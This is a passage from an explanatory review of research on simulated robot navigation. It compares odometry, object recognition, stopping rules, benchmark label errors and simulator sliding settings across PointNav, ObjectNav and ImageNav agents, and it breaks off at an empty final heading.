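If the policy simply follows the vector, better odometry alone should improve its success. Zhao and colleagues' odometry was off by about 1 cm in position and 0.4° in heading per step, which adds up to a large miss over a long run. Partsey and colleagues kept one policy fixed and improved the odometry in stages. Their odometry network learned to predict an agent's true movement from pairs of colour and depth images, recorded along the paths of an agent that knew the building.

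The researchers improved the network by giving it the agent's last action as an input. A turn and a forward step produce different kinds of motion and different errors, so the action narrows down the likely estimates. They also made extra training pairs by mirroring both images or reversing their order, either of which turns a left turn into a right turn. During navigation, they altered the image pairs for each turn in the same ways. The network produced four estimates, one from the original pair and three from altered versions, then converted them back and averaged them. The researchers also used more training data and a larger network.

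| Odometry in Partsey and colleagues' agent (each row adds to the one above) | Success | SPL | SoftSPL | Average distance from goal at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network, 0.5 million image pairs | 64.0% | 0.519 | 0.726 | 0.58 m |
| Knows the last action | 72.1% | 0.575 | 0.734 | 0.43 m |
| Mirrored and reversed pairs | 77.0% | 0.615 | 0.739 | 0.37 m |
| 1.5 million pairs | 85.2% | 0.684 | 0.749 | 0.32 m |
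| Larger network | 88.0% | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.27 m |
| 5 million pairs | 96.0% | 0.766 | 0.764 | 0.20 m |
| Exact GPS+Compass instead of odometry | 99.8% | 0.798 | 0.770 | 0.16 m |

Success rose by 32 percentage points from the first row to the last odometry row, while SoftSPL rose by less than 0.04, so the policy had already been choosing good routes. The best version succeeded in 94% of runs on the 2021 competition's test set.

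The odometry generalizes less well than the policy. When Partsey and colleagues moved the agent from Gibson to Matterport3D buildings without retraining, success fell to 94.4% with exact localization but to 79.4% with odometry. The agent navigates without a built-in map, but they caution that a map might still improve localization over long distances and that the network could have learned some map-like representation.

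### Collisions when most runs succeed

Recent PointNav systems differ considerably from these recurrent agents. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepresentNav, which is built on a language model that accepts images. It learned by imitating expert paths, and it plans eight waypoints at a time instead of choosing a single step. The same model also follows people and spoken-style route instructions. On a point-goal benchmark of simulated homes and commercial buildings, it succeeded in 95.0% of runs, compared with 91.0% for SPAN-Nav, from earlier in 2026, and 65.7% for InternVLA-N1, from 2025. Its SPL was no better than SPAN-Nav's, at 0.867 against 0.869.

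With success this high, Chen and colleagues found that versions of their system differed mainly in collisions over 4,000 test runs. The simplest version used only the language model's own image features. Others added three pretrained vision networks, which specialise in recognising objects, estimating 3D shape and following motion. The policy either received these networks' final outputs or learned which of their internal layers to draw on. The full system also predicts a compressed description of what its cameras will show over the next 1.6 seconds.

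| Version of RepresentNav | Success | SPL | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's own image features | 79.65% | 0.734 | 40.80% |
| With final outputs of three vision networks | 87.30% | 0.802 | 28.70% |
| With a learned mix of their layers instead | 93.45% | 0.843 | 18.05% |
| With the learned mix and prediction | 95.00% | 0.867 | 13.45% |

The last change raised success by less than two points but cut collisions by a quarter. A run that reaches the right spot counts as a full success even if the robot hits something on the way. In the full system, the shares of successful runs and runs with a collision add up to 108.45%, so at least 8.45% of runs were successes with a collision. For the simplest version, at least 20.45% were. Another benchmark that Chen and colleagues used counts only collision-free arrivals as successes. RepresentNav scored 97.5% on it, while four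 older models scored between 20% and 28%.

Some of the smaller differences may be chance variation between training runs. When Chen and colleagues trained the system without prediction and changed the number of layers in the part that mixes the vision networks, success varied between 91.15% and 93.45%, with no steady improvement, and collisions varied between 16.10% and 18.40%. With prediction, collisions fell to 13.45%, which is outside that range, so prediction probably helps. The choice of what to predict also matters, since collisions rose to 22.00% when the system predicted the language model's own image features instead of the learned mix.

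A small experiment suggests that the policy uses its internal predictions. For 200 recorded observations, Chen and colleagues replaced these predictions with ones from a different scene and left the camera images unchanged. The planned waypoints moved by about 5 cm on average, and their average error relative to the expert path grew from 4.4 to 7.1 cm. The effect is modest, and the experiment tested only planned paths, not complete runs.

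In *DeRep*, Jin and Shimada (2026) also found that perceiving obstacles well can matter a great deal even when the agent is given the goal's location. They trained a simulated quadrotor that received the remaining displacement to its goal, and varied only how its depth-image network was pretrained. One network learned to reconstruct depth images, while a second also learned to predict which nearby patches of floor a robot could reach and how long the path to each would be. With policies trained by trial and error, the second network raised success by 15.1 to 21.3 percentage points in all six test conditions, which included unfamiliar obstacle shapes and degraded depth images.

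The improvement was much larger than the difference in how well decoders could recover reachable space from the two networks. A decoder identified reachable patches with 87% accuracy from the reconstruction-only network and 90% from the better one, although its path length estimates were clearly worse from the reconstruction-only network. Both networks therefore contained much of the information about free space, but the policies made much better use of it when they were given the better network.

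## Training experiments with object-category goals

The training method of Wijmans and colleagues, which nearly solved PointNav, did badly when the goal was an object category. In the 2020 Habitat competition, an agent trained with it succeeded in 6.2% of ObjectNav runs, with an SPL of 0.021. The agent had a colour and depth camera, exact GPS+Compass readings and a reward for approaching the object, but no goal vector. In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) worked out why such agents struggled and trained one that did nearly four times as well.

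### Why the PointNav recipe failed

Without a goal vector, an ObjectNav agent can't measure its progress at each step, and its reward is harder to learn from. For example, turning into the left-hand corridor might increase the agent's reward in one building, because there is a chair there, and reduce it in the next. Ye and colleagues attribute the poor results of generic agents to sample inefficiency (the agents learn too little from each step) and overfitting (what they learn works only in the training buildings).

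They made three changes. The agent received a segmentation of its camera image, in which a separate network labels every pixel with an object category, along with a single number giving the share of the view that the goal category fills. It also earned a reward for exploring. Ye and colleagues divided each building into cubes 2.5 m on a side and paid the agent at each step

$$0.25 \times \frac{0.995^{\,t}}{v}$$

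where t is the number of steps since the start of the run and v is the number of steps the agent has spent in its current cube. Entering a new cube is worth almost 0.25 at the start and about 0.09 after 200 steps, while finding the object is worth 2.5. Finally, they added six auxiliary tasks. Some required the network to predict features of its surroundings, two required it to work out which actions led from one view to a later one, and one required it to predict how many new cubes it would enter over the next 16 steps. Each task trained its own small recurrent memory, and the policy acted on a weighted mix of them.

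After 125 million training steps, a twentieth as many as the PointNav agent had, the best version succeeded in 24.5% of runs in the competition's test buildings. The best earlier entry, which built an explicit map, succeeded in 17.9%. The new agent's paths were less efficient, with an SPL of 0.064 against 0.071, because it tended to wander around an object before stopping at it. A version that finished its training on a reward for success alone had a higher SPL, 0.081, but succeeded in only 21.1% of runs. It explored less and sometimes gave up early.

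The auxiliary tasks helped less than the paper's title might suggest. In the validation buildings, the simplest version succeeded in 34.4% of runs. Removing all six tasks and using one large memory lowered this to 30.4%, whereas removing the number for how much of the view the goal fills lowered it to 20.3%.

Poor recognition was a larger problem than overfitting by the policy. With predicted segmentation, an agent from Ye and colleagues that could tilt its camera succeeded in 30.8% of runs in new buildings and 21.7% in training buildings. When they replaced the predictions with the simulator's own labels, its success rates rose to 58.0% and 56.0%. So the policy carried over to new buildings quite well, but the segmentation network gave it poor, flickering labels.

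### Fixed points in the agent's memory

The agent that could tilt its camera spent most of its steps looking at the floor, where it was unlikely to spot a distant object. Ye and colleagues suggest that a plain, steady view helps the agent keep a stable memory. To study the memory, they looked for its *fixed points*, states that the recurrent network leaves almost unchanged when its input stays constant. They held the input at its average value, started from 10,000 memory states from real runs, and adjusted each one until the network barely changed it.

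Close to a fixed point, the update is approximately linear:

$$\Delta h_{t+1} \approx J\,\Delta h_t$$

Here Δh is a small departure from the fixed point, and J is the matrix of the update's slopes. Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the departure by λ. If λ is below 1 in size, the departure shrinks to about 37% of its original size after

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|$$

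steps. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives about 9.5 steps, and 0.99 gives about 100. Counting the directions in which τ exceeds 10 steps gives a rough measure of how many separate quantities the memory could hold for a while.

The researchers compared these counts across six agents. The memory trained to predict coverage generally had the most long-lasting directions. This makes sense because an agent needs some record of old cubes to predict whether the next one is new. Memories with no auxiliary task came next, and those trained on the other tasks had fewer. Ye and colleagues propose that most auxiliary tasks reduce overfitting by confining the memory to fewer lasting directions.

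They also connect memory to two kinds of misbehaviour. An agent that circles through the same rooms may have forgotten visiting them. An agent that approaches the goal early in a run and then walks past may be putting off the stop to collect more exploration reward. The fixed points make the first explanation plausible but don't establish it. The counts indicate only how much a memory could retain, and in a real run the memory never settles because the input changes at every step. The closest thing to a test is an agent trained without the coverage task, which succeeded in 32.4% of runs instead of 34.4%, a difference no larger than the margin of error on either figure. The fixed points also spread over about 20 dimensions, too many for the researchers to match them to any known memory mechanism.

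### How far cleaner labels help

Perfect recognition also helped an earlier agent. In *Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic*, Wahid, Stone and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot with and without a perfect outline of the goal object. Mean SPL was 0.52 with the outline and 0.28 without it. The outline raised SPL for beds from 0.40 to 0.73, but SPL for refrigerators fell from 0.65 to 0.48, perhaps by chance, since the whole test had only 120 runs.

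*SEMNAV* (Flor-Rodríguez-Rabadán, Gutiérrez-Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed test with a stronger agent. The agent learned by imitating 77,000 runs that people steered through HM3D buildings. The researchers gave it the simulator's own segmentation, with either 1,630 fine categories or 40 broad ones, and then deliberately corrupted the labels.

| Visual input in SEMNAV's experiments | Success | SPL |
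|---|---|---|
| Colour image only (PirlNav, an earlier agent) | 60.9% | 0.26 |
| 1,630 categories, no colour image | 65.1% | 0.29 |
| 40 categories, no colour image | 72.9% | 0.34 |
| 40 categories and colour image, with pretrained image networks | 76.2% | 0.36 |
| Same, each category mislabelled with 10% probability | 73.3% | 0.34 |
| Same, with random patches of wrong labels | 69.0% | 0.29 |
| Same, with both errors and ragged object outlines | 64.1% | 0.25 |

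Clean labels improved results by up to 15 percentage points, but combined noise removed most of that gain. PirlNav reported 64.1% for its own version of the colour-only agent, and the noisy labels gave no improvement over that figure. The noise may also have been less harmful than real errors, because a mislabelled category changed from one batch of images to the next, whereas a real segmentation network may mistake the same sofa for a bed from several angles in a row.

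The 40 broad categories worked better than the 1,630 fine ones, which Flor-Rodríguez-Rabadán and colleagues attribute to annotation errors and needless detail in the longer list. Even with perfect labels and further training by trial and error, the best agent failed in 22% of runs. An agent that knows what every pixel shows must still work out where to search and whether it is close enough to stop.

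### Counting the failures

An ObjectNav agent can fail by never finding the object, by accepting a wrong one, or by finding the right one but rejecting it, walking past it or stopping too far away. Ye and colleagues sorted 125 failures by hand from 300 runs with perfect segmentation. The causes varied widely and included poor searches, getting stuck on debris in the 3D scan and ignoring a visible goal. The preprint version, *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav* (2021), gives a rule for each type. For example, a run is a "detection" failure if the goal's largest share of the view was between 2% and 10%, and a "commitment" failure if, in the first 200 steps, the agent came within 1 m of a goal that filled more than 10% of the view. The rules matched the hand labels more than 80% of the time.

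More recent studies have counted failures of systems that combine pretrained object detectors with a map of unexplored space. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CLOSER*, examined 1,000 HM3D runs of one such system, VLFM, which failed in 36.4% of them. They assigned each failure to the first category that fitted: the agent stopped at a wrong object, it detected a right one but rejected or abandoned it, or it never detected a right one. *PSG-Nav* (2026) and *BeliefMapNav* (2025) break down their own systems' failures on HM3D in a similar way. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *STOPWATCH*, classified 703 failures of their agent on HM3D-OVON, the open-vocabulary version of the benchmark, which also tests categories that were never goals in training. They looked at what the agent's perception model reported when the agent stopped or, in runs that timed out, while it was near the goal.

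| Share of failures | Never found the object | Accepted a wrong object | Mishandled the right object | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, VLFM | 9% (includes other) | 53% | 38% | |
| *PSG-Nav* | 40% (mainly other floors and gaps in the scan) | 38% | 22% | |
| *BeliefMapNav* | 50% (37% on another floor) | 48% (includes missed objects) | counted with wrong objects | 2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 13% | 34% | 35% | 17% |

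Search failures range from under a tenth to half, and much of that range comes from stairs. Many of these systems keep a flat map and can't plan a route to another floor. *SOR-Nav* (2026) labels a run "cross-floor" if the nearest goal viewpoint is more than 0.5 m above or below the start. Cross-floor runs made up 58.7% of its 678 failures on the first version of HM3D ObjectNav. The second version, which Wu and colleagues used, has no such runs. Failure rates also vary with the building collection. *A Deployable Embodied Vision-Language Navigation System with Hierarchical Cognition and Context-Aware Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent stopped at a wrong object in 8.8% of HM3D runs and 19.7% of Matterport3D runs.

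Failure counts also poorly predict how much fixing a failure would improve an agent's success rate. Wu and colleagues built a module that checks a candidate object before the agent stops. If the object is too distant or obstructed to judge, the agent moves closer. With this module, VLFM's wrong stops fell from 19.4% to 6.4% of runs, and its rejections of correct objects fell from 13.8% to 9.3%. Together these failures fell by 17.5 points, but success rose by only 2.5 points, from 63.6% to 66.1%. Many runs that no longer ended in a wrong stop instead timed out, ended in a collision or ran out of steps with a candidate still unchecked. A run that ends at the wrong sofa after 60 steps counts as a recognition failure, even if the agent would never have found the correct object.

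### How StopWatch decides to stop

Liu and colleagues began with an ordinary agent, a pretrained vision-language model that they trained to imitate an expert program. The expert heads for *frontiers*, the boundaries between seen and unseen space, until the goal comes into view. In 3,000 HM3D-OVON runs with new goal categories, the agent came within 0.25 m of a valid stopping point in 76.3% of runs but succeeded in only 52.3%. In 536 runs, it reached such a point but kept going until it ran out of actions. In another 507, it stopped in the wrong place without getting near the goal.

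The researchers' explanation is that searching is much the same for every category, so the agent can learn it from any demonstration. Each demonstration contains only one stop, always at an object from a training category, so the agent has little chance to learn what it looks like to reach an object from a new category.

StopWatch uses two models. Before every action, a perception model uses the recent camera frames to write a short text listing up to 16 object categories in view, including the goal if it is visible. It also places the goal's distance in a range, such as "under 0.5 m" or "2–4 m". A second model, the policy, uses the frames and this text to choose the next action. The policy learned when to stop from the expert, which halts within 0.15 m of its destination, facing the object; no fixed rule triggers the stop. In one run with the goal "flower vase", the perception model reported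 a vase within 0.5 m from step 57, and the policy stopped at step 60.

On a corrected version of the benchmark, StopWatch succeeded in 69.6% of 2,309 runs. LightNav-0, the best of the other systems tested, succeeded in 60.8%. The two came near the goal about equally often, in 77.4% and 75.7% of runs, so StopWatch's advantage lies mostly in stopping. Splitting the models was essential. When a single model both wrote the text and chose the actions, success was 50.7%, worse than the 63.6% of a policy with no text at all. (Liu and colleagues left sliding on, so some of the paths may not work on a robot.)

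To find out what the remaining recognition errors cost, they replaced the predicted text with the truth and left the policy alone.

| Text given to StopWatch's policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Predicted categories and distance | 69.6% |
| True distance whenever the goal was correctly listed | 78.6% |
| True categories and distance | 91.6% |
| Exploring expert, for comparison | 96.1% |

An earlier comparison by the same group shows an even larger increase, from 52.3% to 89.3%, but it used two separately trained policies, one with the true text and one without any text, so the difference reflects training as well as recognition. The swap in the table avoids this problem. Besides improving stopping, the swap raised the share of runs in which the agent came near the goal from 77.4% to 93.9%. Most of that gain probably came from runs that the agent would otherwise have ended early at a wrong object,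 since 427 of the 703 failures with predicted text were stops by an agent that had never been near the goal.

Better recognition matters most for unfamiliar categories. On the standard HM3D task, which has six common categories, the true text raised success only from 83.6% to 90.4%. Detecting more goals isn't enough to raise success if false alarms also increase. An off-the-shelf model with 4 billion parameters detected 83.2% of visible goals, compared with 77.9% for StopWatch's own perception model, but using it lowered the policy's success rate from 78.6% to 66.0% (both with the distance correction). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra detected 95.9% and raised success to 81.4%, but took at least nine times as long per step.

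### Path length when the agent has to search

Liu and colleagues object that SPL compares the agent's path with the shortest route to the nearest object, which no agent could know before finding the object. With perfect recognition, their policy succeeded in 91.6% of runs but had an SPL of 0.488, so its successful runs had an average efficiency of 0.53. They also report a version of SPL that replaces the shortest route with the path their exploring expert took in the same run. If the shortest route is 6 m, the expert travels 15 m and the agent travels 18 m, the run scores 0.33 on ordinary SPL and 0.83 on the new measure. On the new measure, the policy with perfect recognition scored 0.681, and StopWatch with predicted text scored 0.507 instead of 0.365.

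The new reference is fairer, but it is still a low standard. The expert explores the same way whatever the goal is, so it doesn't head for the kitchen to find a refrigerator. An agent that does this and beats the expert gets no extra credit, because the score can't exceed 1. People seem to search much more efficiently. The 12 volunteers who steered through unfamiliar homes for Wahid and colleagues succeeded in 86% of runs with an ordinary SPL of 0.80, which is an average efficiency of 0.93 when they succeeded. The homes and goals were different, and the starts were at most 15 m from the goal, but the gap is large enough to suggest that agents travel much farther than searching requires.

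### Runs that no agent can win

Some failures come from faults in the benchmark. HM3D's annotators named objects freely, so one scene has a "couch" and another a "sofa". Under the official HM3D-OVON rules, stopping at a sofa counts as a failure if the goal is "couch". Other objects have a wrong label or none. Liu and colleagues merged 2,408 labels into 540 classes, compared images with their labels by hand, and removed every run whose goal category had repeated errors in that building, which was 23% of the HM3D-OVON runs with new categories.

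They also removed runs without a valid destination. Under their criterion, the agent must stop within 0.25 m of a spot from which the object fills more than 5% of the image. For some goals, no such spot exists, perhaps because the object is too small or too high up. For others, the simulator's map of walkable floor has no path from the starting position to that spot. The researchers excluded these runs regardless of what the agents had done, which removed 16 successes by another system, whose simulated robot had a different body and could reach the goal. Ye and colleagues had already encountered this problem and used a category called "goal bug" for objects with no viewpoint where the agent could stop.

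The exploring expert is given the goals' true locations once they are in view. It succeeded in 72% of runs under the official rules and 96% under the corrected ones. Label faults distort the results of strong agents most. The correction cut StopWatch's failure rate by about a third, from 46.1% to 30.4%. When StopWatch had perfect recognition, the correction cut its failure rate by more than two thirds, from 27.4% to 8.4%. The correction isn't neutral, however, because it changes the success rule as well as the set of runs. The success rate of Uni-NaVid, another system in the comparison, dropped from 62.5% to 49.0% on the six-category task.

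Labelling errors also distort the breakdown of failures by type. *ApexNav* (2025) counts a run as a "false positive" when the agent stops near a detected object and the simulator returns a failure. An agent that stops at a real but unlabelled television is therefore counted as having accepted a wrong object. Such studies attribute a high share of failures to wrong objects, including 57.7% to 64.9% in *MarvisNav* (2026), but some of these failures may be correct stops.

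In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose AI models a colour camera and basic movements, but no depth or position data. They counted a run as a success if it ended within 1 m of a labelled viewpoint. On 100 runs of the second HM3D version, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 91% and a human volunteer in 89%. Under the usual 0.1 m limit, the volunteer would have scored 55%, despite reporting success in more than 95% of runs. People who can already see the bed in front of them have no reason to move closer to a viewpoint that isn't visible to them.

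Zhou and colleagues also reviewed 63 failures by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 300 runs across three ObjectNav benchmarks. The target was in view in 39 of them. Of the rest, sixteen were unfinished searches, five were stops at wrong objects, two had unreachable goals and one involved a disputed category. A model did most of the sorting, and no human independently checked it. If all 39 were really successes, the failure rate would be 8% instead of 21%, but an agent can see an object without having properly approached it. Unfinished searches would then outnumber wrong objects by about three to one. In StopWatch's failures, by contrast, wrong objects were more than twice as common as runs that timed out before the agent got near the goal.

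## Training experiments with image goals

Once an ImageNav agent's view overlaps with its goal photograph, the relative pose between the two would give it a displacement to follow. An agent could learn to estimate that pose from labelled examples, or it might learn to do so while being trained to reach goals. Monaci and colleagues tested the second possibility by training agents that differed mainly in how they compared the current view with the photograph. They found that the agents learned much less from reward alone than earlier results had suggested.

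### Three ways to compare two images

In *late fusion*, one network encodes the current view, another encodes the goal photograph, and the agent compares the results. In the convolutional version that Monaci and colleagues tested, each network outputs a list of 128 numbers. Both lists may indicate a kitchen with a wooden table, but most of the detail about where the table's corner lies in each picture is lost before the agent compares them.

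*Channel stacking* combines the two images before a single network processes them. A colour image has three layers (red, green and blue), so the two together make one six-layer image. Each filter in the network's first stage covers the same small window in both images, so it can detect whether they agree there. If a door handle is at the left edge of one image and the right edge of the other, only later stages, which cover wider areas, can connect the two. A variant called *SpaceToDepth* repacks each 4 × 4 block of pixels as extra layers, so each filter covers a larger area.

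*Cross-attention* divides each image into small patches. For each patch in one image, the network computes a weight for every patch in the other. A patch showing a door handle can then draw most of its information from the matching patch, wherever it is in the other image. This is the most direct way to find matching points, but the network still has to learn which patches match.

Zhu and colleagues' original agent used late fusion. Later researchers often made the comparison easier by letting the agent look in every direction at once. Mezghani and colleagues used four cameras and added a memory of places visited. They trained a separate network to predict whether two panoramas lay within 10 steps of each other on a random walk, and the agent stored a view only if the network predicted that it was far from every stored view. The agent succeeded in 69% of Gibson runs. Success fell from 78%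 on the easiest third of runs, where the goal was 1.5 to 3 m away, to 60% on the hardest third, where it was 5 to 10 m away.

### FGPrompt and DEBiT

Two later systems passed a 90% success rate with one forward-facing colour camera and no depth or position sensor. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained one of them, *FGPrompt*, from reward alone. Its simplest version stacks the goal image and the current camera image and feeds them to a small convolutional network with SpaceToDepth. After 500 million training steps, this version succeeded in 90.4% of Gibson runs, and a version with a larger network reached 92.3%.

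In shorter training runs of 50 million steps, late fusion reached a success rate of 13.0% and channel stacking reached 78.9%. Joining the images at their edges gave 54.8%, although the network received the same pixels as in channel stacking. Sun and colleagues also built a version in which the goal photograph's features scale and shift those of the current view partway through the network. Its success rate was 77.3% when the goal features kept their positions in the image, but only 32.0% when the researchers first averaged them over the whole picture, so the agent evidently needs to know where details are as well as which details are present. Blanking out walls, floors and other background in the photograph lowered success from 77.3% to 64.4%, so most of the useful cues seem to come from objects.

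FGPrompt's reward encourages this comparison more than a standard reward does. Within 1 m of the goal, the agent receives extra reward for turning towards the view in the goal image. It receives 5 for stopping within 1 m, or 10 if it also faces within 25° of the goal camera's heading.

*End-to-End (Instance)-Image Goal Navigation through Correspondence as an Emergent Phenomenon* (Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues, 2024) presents DEBiT, a system whose cross-attention network instead learned two other tasks before it navigated. First, the researchers hid parts of one image and trained the network to fill them in using a second view of the same scene. Then they trained it on nearly 69 million image pairs to output the relative pose and a visibility score, the share of the goal image's patches that also appear in the current view. When the overlap was too small, they trained only the visibility score.

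They then froze this network and used reward to train the rest of the agent, including a smaller visual network that receives only the current view and deals with obstacles and free space.

Both pre-training steps helped, image completion more than pose training. After 100 million navigation steps, the mid-sized DEBiT succeeded in 6.8% of runs without pre-training, 23.6% with pose training alone, 65.7% with image completion alone and 81.2% with both. The network's attention weights tended to link matching parts of the two images, although it had not been trained on labelled matches. Pose training did not help a late-fusion agent, which scored 10.1% without it and 8.0% with it. When Bono and colleagues added small trainable layers to the largest frozen network, success reached 94.0%.

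However, a policy given only DEBiT's predicted pose and visibility, instead of the network's full output, reached just 20% success in training, so DEBiT doesn't work simply as a pose sensor. The estimates may have been too unreliable when the views barely overlapped, or the policy may depend on other information in the full output.

In published results, FGPrompt's small network, which had no pre-training, had scored nearly as high as DEBiT. If reward alone could achieve this performance, researchers could train pose estimation without pose labels.

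### Success with and without sliding

Monaci and colleagues found that the two systems had been trained with different simulator settings. DEBiT's published code turns sliding off, while FGPrompt's leaves it on. They confirmed FGPrompt's setting by installing and running its code. They then trained each design with and without sliding in the same Gibson buildings, with the same reward and recurrent policy, for 500 million steps. The table gives success rates for agents tested with the same sliding setting used in their training.

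| How the agent compares the images | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Late fusion with SpaceToDepth | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| Late fusion, transformer network | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| Stacked | 83.2% | 44.6% |
| Stacked with SpaceToDepth (FGPrompt's design) | 83.6% | 31.7% |
| Stacked, transformer network | 71.1% | 35.3% |
| Cross-attention, no pre-training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
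| Cross-attention, pre-trained (DEBiT) | 90.5% | 81.7% |

Late fusion did badly under both settings. The stacked agents did well with sliding, but without it their success rates fell by roughly half or more, while DEBiT lost less than 9 percentage points. Monaci and colleagues conclude that FGPrompt's success came mostly from the simulator setting, and that pre-training is still essential under realistic conditions. (One summary line in their paper labels "Sliding=True" as the realistic setting, but the tables and the rest of the text show that they mean False.)

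Apart from pre-training, DEBiT differs from the stacked agents in being much larger and having a second visual network. But its size and design can't explain its success by themselves, because the same agent never reached a goal without pre-training. The size of its recurrent memory mattered little, since replacing two layers of 128 units with one layer of 512 raised the success rate without sliding from 81.7% to 83.7%.

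The experiment is less conclusive about FGPrompt's full training method, because Monaci and colleagues rewarded agents for approaching and reaching the goal but left out FGPrompt's bonus for facing the photographed view. That bonus might have given the stacked agents more practice at comparing images, which might have improved their results without sliding.

### Moving weights between agents

The scores may be lower only because the task is harder without sliding. An agent that hits a wall is often stuck and has to turn before it can carry on. To find out whether the stacked agents had also learned less, Monaci and colleagues took an agent with FGPrompt's design that had trained with sliding and tested it without. It succeeded in 54.6% of runs, compared with 31.7% for the agent that had trained without sliding. A further 100 million training steps without sliding raised the first agent's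 success rate to 65.7%.

Agents normally do best in the conditions they trained in, as DEBiT did. The DEBiT agent trained with sliding succeeded in 59.5% of runs without sliding. Further training raised its success rate to 79.6%, slightly below the 81.7% achieved by the DEBiT agent that had never used sliding.

The researchers then moved only parts of the stacked agent and trained the remaining parts from scratch without sliding.

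| Weights taken from the agent trained with sliding | Transferred weights kept fixed | Transferred weights trained further |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agent | 54.6% | 65.7% |
| Visual network only | 26.4% | 38.5% |
| Memory and policy only | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| None | 31.7% (all weights trained from scratch) | |

Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent trained without sliding keeps getting stuck, so it rarely completes the last few metres of a run and rarely has a view that overlaps with the photograph. Its visual network therefore gets little practice at comparing the two. With sliding, the agent reaches the goal more often during training, and what the network learns about comparing images is still useful when sliding is off. DEBiT doesn't need this extra practice because its visual network learned to compare images beforehand.

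Transferring the whole agent gave results that fit this account well, but transferring only parts of it gave weaker support. Transferring the visual network alone raised success by only 7 points, and only if the network could keep learning. When the researchers froze it, the agent did worse than one trained from scratch. Leaving out SpaceToDepth helped more, since the plain stacked agent reached 44.6% without any transfer. Most of the benefit depended on transferring the memory and policy together with the visual network they were trained with, so sliding improved how the agent acts as well as what it perceives.

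### Decoding relative pose from the visual network

Monaci and colleagues tested for pose information directly by freezing each agent's visual network and training a decoder on its output. The decoder has about 3 million parameters and predicts the translation, rotation and visibility between the current view and the photograph. It uses the visual features from a single moment, before they enter the recurrent memory, so its results don't show what the agent remembers.

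The researchers built about 68 million image pairs from Gibson, Matterport3D and HM3D buildings. They chose two points in a building, found the shortest path between them, and paired views from 10 places along the path with the view at its end. They tested the decoders on buildings not used in training, and scored pose estimates only where the two views overlapped enough. The strict standard required an estimate within 1 m and 10° of the true pose, and a looser one allowed 2 m and 20°.

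| Visual network | Poses within 1 m and 10° | Poses within 2 m and 20° | Agent's navigation success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion with SpaceToDepth, sliding on | 9.0% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| Stacked, sliding on | 11.4% | 29.3% | 83.2% |
| Stacked with SpaceToDepth, sliding on | 18.4% | 41.6% | 83.6% |
| Stacked with SpaceToDepth, sliding off | 12.5% | 31.9% | 31.7% |
| Whole agent moved and trained further without sliding | 18.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
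| Visual network moved and trained further, new memory and policy | 18.6% | 41.6% | 38.5% |
| Memory and policy moved and kept fixed, new visual network | 5.8% | 22.9% | 0.0% |

The network with FGPrompt's design held more pose information after training with sliding than without (18.4% versus 12.5%), and it kept this advantage when training continued without sliding. This supports the idea that agents which keep getting stuck don't learn to compare images properly. Monaci and colleagues also report a clear correlation between pose accuracy and navigation success. The correlation calculated from their figures under the looser standard is about 0.67 across the 12 agents without pre-training, several of which share weights.

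There are large exceptions, though. Two agents have almost the same pose accuracy, 18.2% and 18.6%, but one succeeds in 65.7% of runs and the other in 38.5%. Under the looser standard, the plain stacked network is no more accurate than late fusion, yet its agent succeeds more than six times as often when sliding is on. The agent may rely on cruder information than a full pose, such as whether the photographed scene lies to the left or right, or whether the two images are becoming more alike.

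Even the better scores are modest for networks that are supposed to have learned pose from navigation. The visual network from the agent that never succeeded still scored 5.8%. DINOv2, a general-purpose image network never trained for navigation, scored 12.9% when it encoded the two images separately, slightly more than the stacked network trained without sliding. A score of 12.5% could therefore come from ordinary image features and a capable decoder. Only the networks that used FGPrompt's design and were trained with sliding clearly exceeded that level.

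DEBiT's network scored 92.1%, but the figure isn't comparable because Bono and colleagues had pre-trained that network to output relative pose, using the correct poses as labels. The decoder therefore largely recovers what the network learned in pre-training.

A correlation also can't show that an agent steers by pose. Training could improve the pose information in an agent's visual features and, separately, its ability to get round obstacles, and the agent might reach its goal more often only because of the second improvement. Monaci and colleagues changed the weights an agent started with, but not the features it used during a run.

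### Early stops, time-outs and long searches

The agents also failed in different ways. Monaci and colleagues divided failures in 994 test runs without sliding into *early stops*, where the agent stopped more than 1 m from the goal, and *time-outs*, where it used up its 1,000 steps. The stacked agent trained without sliding stopped early in most runs, while the one trained with sliding mainly timed out. The latter usually got stuck far from the goal, probably because it had learned to slide along obstacles. DEBiT showed a similar pattern when trained with sliding.

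The researchers attribute the early stops to poor training, but the reward may have contributed. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so the penalty for a run of 1,000 steps is 10, which equals the reward for a success. An agent that is likely to spend the rest of a run against a wall therefore loses less reward by stopping at once, even if it has no evidence that it has reached the goal.

Sun and colleagues added an off-the-shelf matcher to a late-fusion agent, giving the policy the positions of matching points in the two images. Success rose from 13.0% to 41.6%, about half the rate that stacking achieved. They note that the matcher doesn't help when the images show different places, and that this matters most in long runs that start far from the goal.

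Their agents did very badly on the instance task of Krantz and colleagues, where the goal camera differs from the robot's and searches tend to be longer. The stacked version succeeded in 3.4% of runs, and the version that combines features partway through the network in 9.9%. The difference in cameras explains only part of this, because the two versions still succeeded in 64.6% and 70.2% of runs on Gibson when only the goal camera's height, tilt and field of view were varied. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar viewpoints and longer runs caused the rest, and suggest adding an explicit memory for exploration.

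With the extra trainable layers, DEBiT did much better on the instance task after 100 million training steps on it, reaching a best success rate of 61.1%. The system in *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images*, which matches image features explicitly and needs no training on the task, reached 56.1%. Without the extra layers, DEBiT's results were unusable because its pre-training had used only pairs of images from identical cameras.

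### Stopping where the photograph was taken

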